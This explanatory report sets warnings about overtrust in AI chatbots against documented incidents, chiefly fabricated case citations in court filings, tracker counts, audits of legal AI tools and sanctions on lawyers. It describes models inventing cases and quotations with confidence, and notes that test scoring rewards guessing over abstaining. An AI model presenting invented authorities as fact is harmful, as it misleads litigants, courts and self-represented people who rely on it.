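# How Warnings About Overtrusted AI Compare With the Record of Documented Incidents

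## What critics warned of, and how a warning can be checked against a record

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, and other companies soon released their own. The text these models produce is fluent and much of it is true, but some is false and reads just like the rest. From 2021 on, researchers warned that people would believe the false text and that it would end up in courts, hospitals, newsrooms and government offices, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Several technology executives predicted that the mistakes would mostly stop within a year or two. Enough time has passed to compare both the warnings and the predictions with what happened.

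Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which day a museum closes, and it confidently answers Monday when the correct day is Tuesday. This error is a hallucination, a false or invented statement in an AI model's output that reads as fact. If the traveller turns up on Tuesday without checking the museum's website, she has shown overtrust, which means relying on a system's output more than its reliability warrants, usually by not checking it. If she also half remembers finding the door locked on a Tuesday but follows the chatbot's answer anyway, she has shown what psychologists call automation bias, the measured tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgment or other evidence.

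An AI system usually does damage only when it produces something false, such as a hallucination, and someone believes it.

The evidence comes mostly from trackers and audits. A tracker is a maintained public list of incidents of one kind, with stated rules for inclusion. In an audit, researchers ask deployed systems a fixed set of questions and grade the answers to get an error rate. Trackers include errors that occurred in real use, but they lack a denominator (the total number of uses or documents from which the incidents came), so they can't provide an error rate. Audits have a denominator, but the errors they find occur in tests and harm no one.

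### The warnings of 2021 and 2022

The best-known early warning is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender, Gebru and colleagues published twenty months before ChatGPT's release. They argued that readers automatically form a rough picture of who wrote a text and what that person meant, even when no person wrote it. In their account, a language model stitches together forms of words from its training data "without any reference to meaning", so the coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They concluded that seemingly coherent text "heightens the potential for automation bias" and can circulate with no one accountable for its truth.

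The critics' clearest real case came from machine translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The output was fluent, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't easily check it.

Still, it would be an overstatement to say that this paper forecast invented court cases. It mentions automation bias in only a phrase and doesn't measure it, and its discussion of harms is mostly about prejudice and abuse that models pick up from the web.

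Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, came closer to the later trouble. The team, mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, listed 21 risks and marked each one "observed" or "anticipated". Observed meant a well-documented problem that needed a mitigation strategy. Anticipated meant that further analysis had to establish how likely the harm was, and under what circumstances. They marked these risks as follows:

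| Observed in 2021 | Anticipated in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Spreading false or misleading information | Overreliance on systems that seem human |
| Material harm from false information, for example in medicine or law | Cheaper and more effective disinformation |
| Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

So false output had already been observed, while the overreliance that humanlike chatbots encourage was still a prediction. Even a risk labeled "observed" may not have harmed anyone. The example given for material harm is a medical chatbot built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Medical practitioners tested it by asking whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it gave the alarming reply "I think you should".

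The DeepMind team also explained why they did not expect the errors to go away. A model estimates which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. A model trained only on true statements, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may still assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". The team concluded that making models bigger would not fully solve this on its own. They also warned that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

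Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2022) published *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, which borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. They wrote that developers train these models to produce plausible text, and that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". For many applications, they added, "even a 10% failure rate is too high". They expected better models to help little, because the ability to sound convincing was improving just as fast.

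Critics could already point to an incident on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for points. Users had posted thousands of wrong answers from ChatGPT. Because the answers had the right style, experts had to vet them one at a time, and the company banned ChatGPT answers within the week.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, thought the accuracy problem "not necessarily hopeless" and rejected the claim that misinformation would soon overwhelm the web. They also thought it "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, for learning or in place of a search engine. Far more people were eventually exposed to the errors than Narayanan and Kapoor had thought likely.

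### What makes a warning checkable

A warning can be checked against a record if it has a stated harm, a date, and something to count. None of the three warnings above has all three. Bender and colleagues named harms but gave no date or number. Weidinger and colleagues labeled each risk "anticipated" or "observed" but gave no threshold for moving a risk from the first label to the second. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a number, 10%, but as a standard for acceptable use rather than a prediction.

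None of them set out to write forecasts, so this isn't much of a criticism, but "people will believe fluent falsehoods" is too broad to check. Someone has to turn it into a narrower claim in a field where other people keep records. Judges, for instance, write down why they sanction a lawyer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, forecast a death linked to a chatbot, which is at least the kind of event that leaves a record.

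### The forecasts that hallucination would fade

The optimists gave dates, which makes them easier to score.

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, posted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* records the exchange that followed. Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction and reported no reply. He later posted that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still goes wrong 20% of the time. An error rate that high would hardly fit the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but the definition comes from Marcus, an opponent, so it warrants some caution.

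In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a question in New Delhi from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses language models to invent recipes and worries about hallucinated ingredients. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, reported that Altman thought his company would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these". That meant between December 2024 and June 2025.

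Others were bolder or vaguer. Marcus told The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months, and had then declined a $100,000 wager. Only Marcus's side of that story is on record there. The headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) gave the view of a former Google researcher, and "solvable" is a slippery word, because a problem can be solvable for decades. Crovitz himself, co-chief executive of the news-rating company NewsGuard, predicted that 2024 would be the year models "begin to stop" making things up. It is hard to see what could have proved him wrong. His reasoning was better than his wording: AI companies sell to businesses and governments that insist on reliable answers, so they have a commercial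 motive to fix the fault. (NewsGuard also licenses its ratings to Microsoft for exactly this purpose, so he had a motive too.)

Hoffman's three months, if Marcus remembers them correctly, were a plain miss. Altman's forecast splits in two. The part about no longer talking about hallucinations failed, and his own company supplied the proof, because OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* discusses models that it released after his two years were up. The "much better place" is harder to judge. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

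| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer given | 1% | 52% |

The share of wrong answers fell by about two thirds, but only because the newer model declined to answer more often. It was right slightly less often than the older model, and when it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time (26 out of every 48 answers).

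The table may also help explain why the problem has persisted. If a test rewards only correct answers, a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so a guess can only help. If a right answer instead gained a point and a wrong one lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. OpenAI's explanation is that most published benchmarks use the first kind of scoring. There is also a commercial incentive to let models guess. At a 2023 conference covered in ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, Altman said that developers could get a model to stay silent unless it was fully sure, but that it would lose "the magic that people like so much".

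In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that accuracy had improved, helped by retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and bases its answer on them. But accuracy was still "not 100%", and chatbots still encouraged people to mistake a polished answer for a correct one.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested six text-generating models on American case law in October 2026. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (the point the earlier court decided) blanked out. The model had to choose the right holding from a list. When the right holding was always on the list, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, was wrong 11.8% of the time. Demir then removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the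 option "none of these". On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding 37.8% of the time, and the worst model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, did so 85.6% of the time.

Gemini's two figures fall on either side of Suleyman's 20% threshold. The model passes when a correct answer is available and fails when none is. Suleyman's forecast was wrong if "largely eliminated" has its ordinary meaning, but it can't be scored on the definition Marcus attributes to him, because Suleyman never named a test. OpenAI also notes that some models reach nearly 100% on simple tests like SimpleQA, which further complicates the scoring.

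Demir's figures shouldn't carry too much weight either. They cover only law, and they measure how models choose from a list, which is different from inventing a case from nothing. Most of the models were also small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of autumn 2026. Demir cites a separate study of eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

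The critics also made a forecast in 2023, and it should be held to the same rule. "This isn't fixable," Emily Bender told O'Brien. Her quotation prompted a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* Traders at one point put the chance of a fix at 8%, although its creator had promised only to "evaluate" the question at the end of the year and had specified nothing to count. Bender has been right so far in the weak sense that errors remain. Her more interesting claim was that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be ones readers are less likely to notice, "because they are more obscure". She gave no date, but a good tracker could detect such a change.

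### What a count is made of

Suppose a tracker lists 1,000 incidents one year and 1,500 the next. The obvious reading is that AI got worse, and it may well be mistaken. Four quantities multiply together to give the number on the list:

recorded incidents = uses × error rate × share left unchecked × share detected and published

"Left unchecked" here means that the person who should have caught the error did not catch it. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

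| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 3% |
| Errors produced | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share left unchecked | 20% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Share detected and published | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The tracker's count rises by half, while the risk that any single use lets an error through falls by 70%, from 2% to 0.6%. A critic who cites the count and an executive who cites the error rate would both be correct.

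Overtrust affects the third factor and can cancel out an improvement in the second. If the better system in the later year led people to relax and leave two thirds of the errors unchecked instead of a fifth, the risk per use would be back at 2% despite the better engineering.

The DeepMind team's point about the 99% model can be analyzed the same way. If both models are used equally, one that errs 1% of the time lets more errors through than one that errs 50% of the time only if people are more than fifty times as likely to leave its errors unchecked. That is a large difference to assume. The argument is stronger when it rests on the first factor, how much each model is used, because many people will bring serious work to a model that is nearly always right, and hardly anyone would bring it to one that is wrong half the time.

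The last factor, the share of errors that someone detects and publishes, causes the most trouble in practice. If that share doubles from 5% to 10%, the later year has 3,000 recorded incidents with no additional harm. Detection also varies greatly between fields. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check each citation, while a person who follows bad health advice at home may never learn that it was bad. A difference between the counts of court cases and medical errors therefore reflects differences in detection more than differences in harm.

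The four factors are also not independent. If the surviving errors are obscure ones, as Bender forecasts, readers would miss more of them, and so would the people who compile trackers. If the unchecked share in the later year is 40% and the detected share is 2%, 60,000 errors get through, three times the earlier figure, while the tracker shows 1,200 incidents, up by only a fifth.

### The four verdicts

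Each warning gets one of four verdicts.

"Grew" means that the harm spread as warned. It refers to the total harm that got through, not the risk per use, so the verdict in the table above would be "grew" even though each use became safer. A rising count justifies this verdict only if the rise is larger than better detection could plausibly explain, or if an audit or official inquiry also indicates that the harm grew.

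"Contained" means that the harm occurred but stayed small. A short list of incidents is not enough to show this, because the list would also be short if nobody had looked. Showing it requires either a denominator for the incident count or a thorough search that found little.

"Shifted" means a different failure became the main one. If invented court cases were replaced by real cases cited for claims they don't support, a tracker that listed only the invented ones would show an improvement even though judges had noticed none.

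"Cannot be scored" means that the record is too thin to tell. It does not count in the optimists' favour, or in the critics'.

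## Invented case citations in court filings

Courts are a good place to test the warnings because when a lawyer supports an argument by citing a decision that doesn't exist, the judge will often say so in a public written order.

Two warnings aimed at the courts appeared around the turn of 2024. In the US Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "any use of AI requires caution and humility". He mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs citing non-existent cases, adding in brackets, "Always a bad idea." He also saw promise in AI for people of limited means. This worried Butterick, who asked in *Roberts on AI and the judiciary* whether the court that recommended a chatbot, the company that made it, or the person who used it should be responsible if it gave someone without a lawyer a harmful made-up answer about a bankruptcy filing.

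The other warning, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), tested four language models on randomly chosen cases from each level of the US federal courts. Some questions asked only whether a case existed, while others asked what the court had held. On questions with a checkable answer, the models hallucinated between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% of the time (Meta's Llama 2). They did better on newer and more prominent cases. They often accepted false premises in the questions, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

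These rates don't mean that 58% of the citations in a chatbot's brief will be fake, because a case drawn at random is usually obscure, whereas a model drafting a brief can fill it with famous ones. Still, Dahl and colleagues had good reason to worry about who would be hurt. Many lawyers hoped that cheap chatbots would help people who can't afford representation, but Dahl and colleagues wrote that if the models don't know the law, wide adoption "might unintentionally worsen rather than eliminate current disparities". They thought sophisticated lawyers might be less vulnerable.

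### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known incident had happened half a year earlier. A man had sued the airline Avianca for personal injury in a New York federal court, and the airline asked the judge to dismiss the case. His lawyers needed precedents to oppose the request, but their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT.

According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers' filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations and citations to other cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers who had filed them stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations.

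On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. Castel found bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He penalized the lawyers for the original mistake, for failing to ensure that their filings were accurate, and for standing by the fake cases when they should have corrected the record.

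This is a very clear case of overtrust. The lawyers did not check the chatbot's output, and when others told them to, they asked the same chatbot for proof.

Three years later, a lawyer in Louisiana did something similar, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported. He had written a draft with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and his law clerk caught fabricated quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that the cited decisions either did not contain or did not support. He wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," fined the lawyer $1,000, and sent him on a three-hour course.

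### What the main database counts

Most of the statistics on this subject go back to one list, started by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris. He was telling his students that hallucination limits the use of AI in law when he realised he had no data on the size of the problem, so he began collecting some.

Each of Charlotin's entries is a legal decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. The decision must also discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations but includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the AI use, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

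The database misses any fake citation that the other side spotted and the author withdrew before a judge wrote about it. It also contains many decisions in which nobody was punished. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the database's US entries involving lawyers in October 2026 and found that 116 of 587 carried a flag for a professional sanction. A headline that treats the database's total as the number of lawyers sanctioned is wrong, both because many entries led to no punishment and because most of the US entries don't involve lawyers.

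The list also shows that *Mata* was not the first case of its kind. In May 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia rejected the legal authorities cited by a man who had prepared his own case, possibly with a chatbot's help, calling them "fictitious."

### Has the number levelled off?

The total has risen nearly nineteenfold in seventeen months. The dated counts below come from the programmer Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's page, and Vaquill AI and Demir.

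| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 2.1 |

In September 2026 Charlotin said that cases had plateaued. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) says that filings with hallucinated citations "are growing steadily".

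These statements sound contradictory, but both can be true. The three Princeton researchers plotted the cumulative total, which can only go up. Five new cases a day is a plateau if you look at the daily rate and steady growth if you look at the total. The team made a stronger claim in a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, where they described fabricated citations as appearing "at an accelerating rate". The table supports that up to the first months of 2026. After May it doesn't. (The last row covers nine days, which is too short to mean much.)

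The daily rate is a rough measure, though, because Charlotin also adds old decisions when he finds them. We can estimate how many from Demir's figures. Of the 2,203 cases listed on 19 October, 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The whole database held only 712 at the end of December, so about 227 of the cases added since then, or 15%, were old ones.

Sorting the cases by the year of the decision gives a clearer comparison. The 1,264 decisions from 2026 average 4.3 a day, and that rate will rise as more turn up. Bloomberg Government reported that about 90% of the first 712 dated from 2025. Even if all 227 decisions found late also belong to 2025, that year averages about 2.4 a day. Courts are writing these decisions nearly twice as often as they did last year, whether or not the rate has been flat since the spring.

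Another possible explanation for the flat stretch is that Charlotin can add only so many cases a day. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September, and said, "It's really starting to feel a bit too much." The rate has stayed near that level since. If his time is the limit, the rate would stay flat even while the number of filings kept growing. This is only a suspicion, because other people send him cases and his remark doesn't show that he had a backlog.

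A separate British list shows no sign of a plateau. Lee (2026), a barrister, had listed 76 cases by 3 September, according to *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and reached 100 on 28 October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He added about three entries a week between those dates, up from about one a week over the previous eighteen months. His numbers are small, he adds entries in batches, and he includes suspected and disputed cases, so the two-month increase could be partly due to when he updated the list.

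The problem has grown. Vaquill AI counts 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Better detection surely accounts for some of this, because judges now know what to look for and older decisions are harder to find, but it seems unlikely to account for a ninetyfold rise. Opposing lawyers already had a reason to check citations in 2023, and in *Mata* they promptly challenged the fake ones.

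### Who files them

Most of the people caught were representing themselves in court without a lawyer. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill AI's count, or 59%. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* put the US split at about 60% self-represented and 40% lawyers. Lee's provisional figures for the UK are 64% self-represented and 18% lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Nearly half of his entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal.

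This fits what Dahl and colleagues feared. Liu and colleagues explain that people without lawyers can't get into the commercial databases where they could check a citation, and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. In one of the earliest entries, from Maine in June 2023, the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees and costs. Canada, by contrast, has a free public database, CanLII, that covers every jurisdiction in the country, so a court there can reasonably expect anyone to find out whether a case exists.

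Most of the entries involve self-represented litigants, but this does not show that they have a higher error rate, because nobody knows how many of them use chatbots or how many do so without trouble. Lee warns that his percentages "do not establish comparative rates of error or misconduct".

The lawyers in the database are more surprising, since they have training, a professional duty to check their citations, and usually some way of doing so. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, with orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She looked up the 129 firms and offices involved and found that half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

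Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers. She doesn't compare her 90% with their share of court filings, so the figure doesn't show that small firms are careless. She does give a plausible explanation, which is that these lawyers have too many cases and too little support staff, and AI seems to solve both problems. Large firms have the same trouble less often. According to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for a filing with three dozen errors, some of them fake passages attributed to real cases.

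When Pfefferkorn downloaded the database in October 2025, it held 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants alongside her 114 involving lawyers. A year later, the self-represented cases had grown 5.5 times and the lawyer cases 5.1 times. Lawyers had heard far more warnings than the general public during that year, including formal guidance from their professional bodies, yet their cases grew only slightly more slowly.

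### Free chatbots

The study of eight ChatGPT generations that Demir cites, by Liu and colleagues, bears on whether the chatbots themselves got worse. The researchers wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those that had got people into trouble in real courts. They gave the prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations.

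The researchers looked up all the citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the reference led to a case with a different name. One citation, for instance, gave "995 F.2d 348" for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The test misses subtler errors, so the true rates are higher.

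The older GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

The free models' rate of invented citations fell from 25% to 1.23%, then rose to 6.57%, still well below where it started. Whether that counts as progress depends on what the user does with the output. If a brief contains 20 citations and the errors are independent, which is a simplification, the chance of at least one invented case is over 99% at the 25% rate, 74% at 6.57%, and 22% at 1.23%. Someone who files ten unchecked briefs written by the best of these models should expect about two to contain an invented case.

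The newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The typical case GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark that other courts had cited more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. Obscure precedents may well suit an argument better, but they take longer to check, and a judge is less likely to spot an error from memory.

The experiment tested only free models, and only through the end of 2025, so it can't show how the strongest models perform. A paid model that spends longer on each answer and looks up its sources could do much better, or could fail in other ways. In one part of its blog post, the team limits the finding to "Free- or low-cost-tier" models, but it presents the finding under the heading "New AI models still hallucinate, and often more than before", which is broader than what the team tested. Self-represented litigants, however, are most likely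 to use a free chatbot, so the experiment tests the right kind of model for them.

### Tools sold to lawyers

Legal publishers told customers they had a solution. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext claimed its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". These products use retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on the publisher's own database.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the claims with over 200 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't choose questions to suit a result. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 on its own. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, answering 65% of the questions correctly. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately, and Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete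 answer, or none, to more than 60%.

These percentages are not comparable with the ones from Princeton. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or claimed that a source supported something it didn't, so an answer that cited only real cases could still count as one.

This definition explains how the marketing and the audit can both be accurate. A link to a real case is hallucination-free in the sense that the case exists, but the sentence before it may still be wrong. Retrieval is particularly prone to this error in law because a search for similar wording can bring up a case from the wrong state or one that a later court has overruled. In an early test, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tools also invented material, as when Westlaw's described a paragraph of the federal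 bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

Such errors have reached judges. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided in May 2025, a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to outline a brief. According to Charlotin's entry, colleagues at two firms, one of them the very large K&L Gates, copied the outline's citations into the brief without verifying them. After the court's special master queried two citations, the firms filed a corrected version that still contained six hallucinations. The sanction was $31,100. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

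The database can't show whether AI products made for lawyers are safer in practice than ordinary chatbots. Courts usually don't record which tool was used. Vaquill AI found a tool named in 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those named some version of ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product made for lawyers. Comparing the two would require knowing how many lawyers use each.

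### Real cases, wrongly cited

Lawyers call an invented case fabricated authority. Misrepresented authority is a real case cited for a point it doesn't support. It is harder to catch because looking up the case only confirms that it exists, so someone has to read the opinion. If models improve in the way Bender predicted, with fewer but more obscure errors, courts should see a shift from fabricated to misrepresented authority.

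Misrepresented authority is common. Demir reports it in 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list in October 2026. Early that month, a federal court in New York considered filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

A high share of misrepresentations does not mean that the share is rising. Blaze News, a conservative outlet, gave rounded figures from the same database in July: about 750 misrepresentations among some 1,800 cases, also 42%. About 1,500 of those cases, or 83%, involved fabricated case law. A single case can involve both. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications and seven misrepresentations, so misrepresentation has been present from the beginning. Fabrication is also the most common problem when errors are counted instead of cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*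 (2026) relays an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict, in which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

The verdict "shifted" would therefore be premature, since fabrication is still the main failure. It could be right in a few years, mainly because of AI citation checking rather than changes in how models write. Liu and colleagues tested such checking by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs. Their best system, built on GPT-5, caught every non-existent case and 84% of the misrepresentations, but judging by the paper's overall scores, well over half of its flags were mistaken. A court that screened filings this way could eliminate invented cases with fairly little effort, since a database lookup is enough to check each alarm. Confirming a misrepresentation would still require a person to spend time reading.

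### Publicity, better models and fines

Several people expected the problem to go away, and some have since admitted they were wrong. When the *Mata* story broke in 2023, Willison suspected that it would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In May 2025 he quoted himself and called the assumption naive. An appellate lawyer had also thought the case would serve as a cautionary tale, but later wrote "I was wrong" in Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts*.

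Willison hoped that publicity about *Mata* would lead to fewer repeats, but there were hundreds more. Only 14 US entries from 2024 involved lawyers, so at the end of that year his prediction could still have seemed right. The publicity may have prevented some cases, since lawyers who read about *Mata* and began checking their citations don't appear in any database.

In February 2025, Lee knew of two or three British cases and assumed that better models would have made the problem insignificant by now. "I was proved wrong," he wrote at his hundredth entry. In the Princeton results, the biggest improvement in the free models had already happened by mid-2024, before he made the prediction and before the number of cases rose sharply. Better models did not prevent the rise, presumably because more people used them and many still didn't check.

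Judges have tried fining lawyers who cite invented cases. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Much larger sums followed, mostly because opposing lawyers began to claim for the hours they spent searching for fake cases. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. The largest figure in Vaquill AI's count of US lawyer cases is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their filing but kept the legal claims that relied on them, and it called this a cover-up.

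These are exceptions. Across the 158 US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, less than the *Mata* lawyers had to pay in 2023. An Indiana court wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", and typical sanctions have remained fairly small since. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get the profession's attention.

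Lawyers probably fear suspension more than a fine. In November 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, though he had to serve only 90 days. He had discovered his fake citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. The same month a judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one case and barred two of them from her district for two years.

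In several of these rulings, the judges wrote that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the invented citations at once. That gives lawyers a stronger reason to confess once they are caught than to check their citations before filing.

### A drop in the ocean?

Together, these cases are few compared with the amount of litigation in the United States. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) made this point when the database held 719 cases, which it called "just a drop in the ocean". It suggested that the share would probably stay small even if undetected cases were included.

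UNC Law Library counted about 720 entries from US federal courts by June 2026, and the Princeton team cites 633,000 civil cases pending in those courts in 2025. That is about one entry for every 880 pending cases. The ratio is crude because it compares three years of entries with the cases open at one time. A single case can also contain dozens of filings, so dividing by the number of filings would give a smaller share.

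The counterargument is that most of the errors go unrecorded. Marcus, in *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law*, called the recorded cases "probably a tiny fraction" of the total. For an error to reach the database, someone has to notice it, a judge has to write about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors has to find the decision. If a case settles early, the error may go unnoticed, and if an opponent points out the fake citation in an email, the matter may end before a judge writes about it. Social Science Space also accepts part of this argument, and says invented law is dangerous because of the cases that go undetected.

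Neither side knows what share of affected cases the database catches, which would settle the question. If fake citations affect 1% of those pending federal cases, the database is catching about one in nine, which is easy to believe. If they affect 10%, it is catching only about one in ninety. That is a lot to assume when opposing parties have a financial interest in finding the mistake, though the interest is weaker when both parties lack lawyers or the sums are small.

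Even so, the small ratio doesn't show that the problem is contained, because the database only includes fakes that were discovered. The harm is also spread unevenly. Charlotin points out that some lawyers caught with hallucinations still win because they were right on the merits. By then, the opponent has paid someone to look for cases that don't exist, and the court has lost hours it needed for other people's disputes. Some fakes have also ended up in judges' own orders.

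To settle the argument, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of recent briefs. The Princeton team's software makes that look feasible. When the team ran it on appellate briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, it found more than ten citation mistakes that the briefs' writers had missed. These were ordinary slips, such as a volume number of 216 instead of 276.

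## Invented authorities used by judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses

An invented case in a lawyer's brief does limited harm if the judge notices it. If the judge believes it, it can end up in a ruling that decides what happens to the parties and that other lawyers may cite. Since 2025, courts in the United States, Canada and India have found invented law in decisions as well as in briefs. In the Indian case, the invented law does not seem to have come from a lawyer.

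### Orders that lawyers draft for judges

In many American courts, a judge who has decided for one side lets that side's lawyer write the order. The judge is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it. This saves time, but it makes it easier for an invented case cited in a brief to end up in a ruling.

In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge seems to have adopted invented citations from the husband's lawyer. The husband had notified his wife of the proceedings by publishing a notice, and she later said he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The judge refused to reopen the case, in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The order indicated that the husband's lawyer had prepared it, and the lawyer's own filing cited the same two cases, along with five others that also appear to be invented.

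The wife pointed out the fake cases in the order when she appealed, and the husband's lawyer replied without addressing the point. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) found that 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's reply were invented or irrelevant, and that one of the invented ones supported a demand for legal fees. The appeal court ordered a new hearing and a $2,500 penalty. It suspected AI but made no finding about who, "or what", had put the fake cases into the order.

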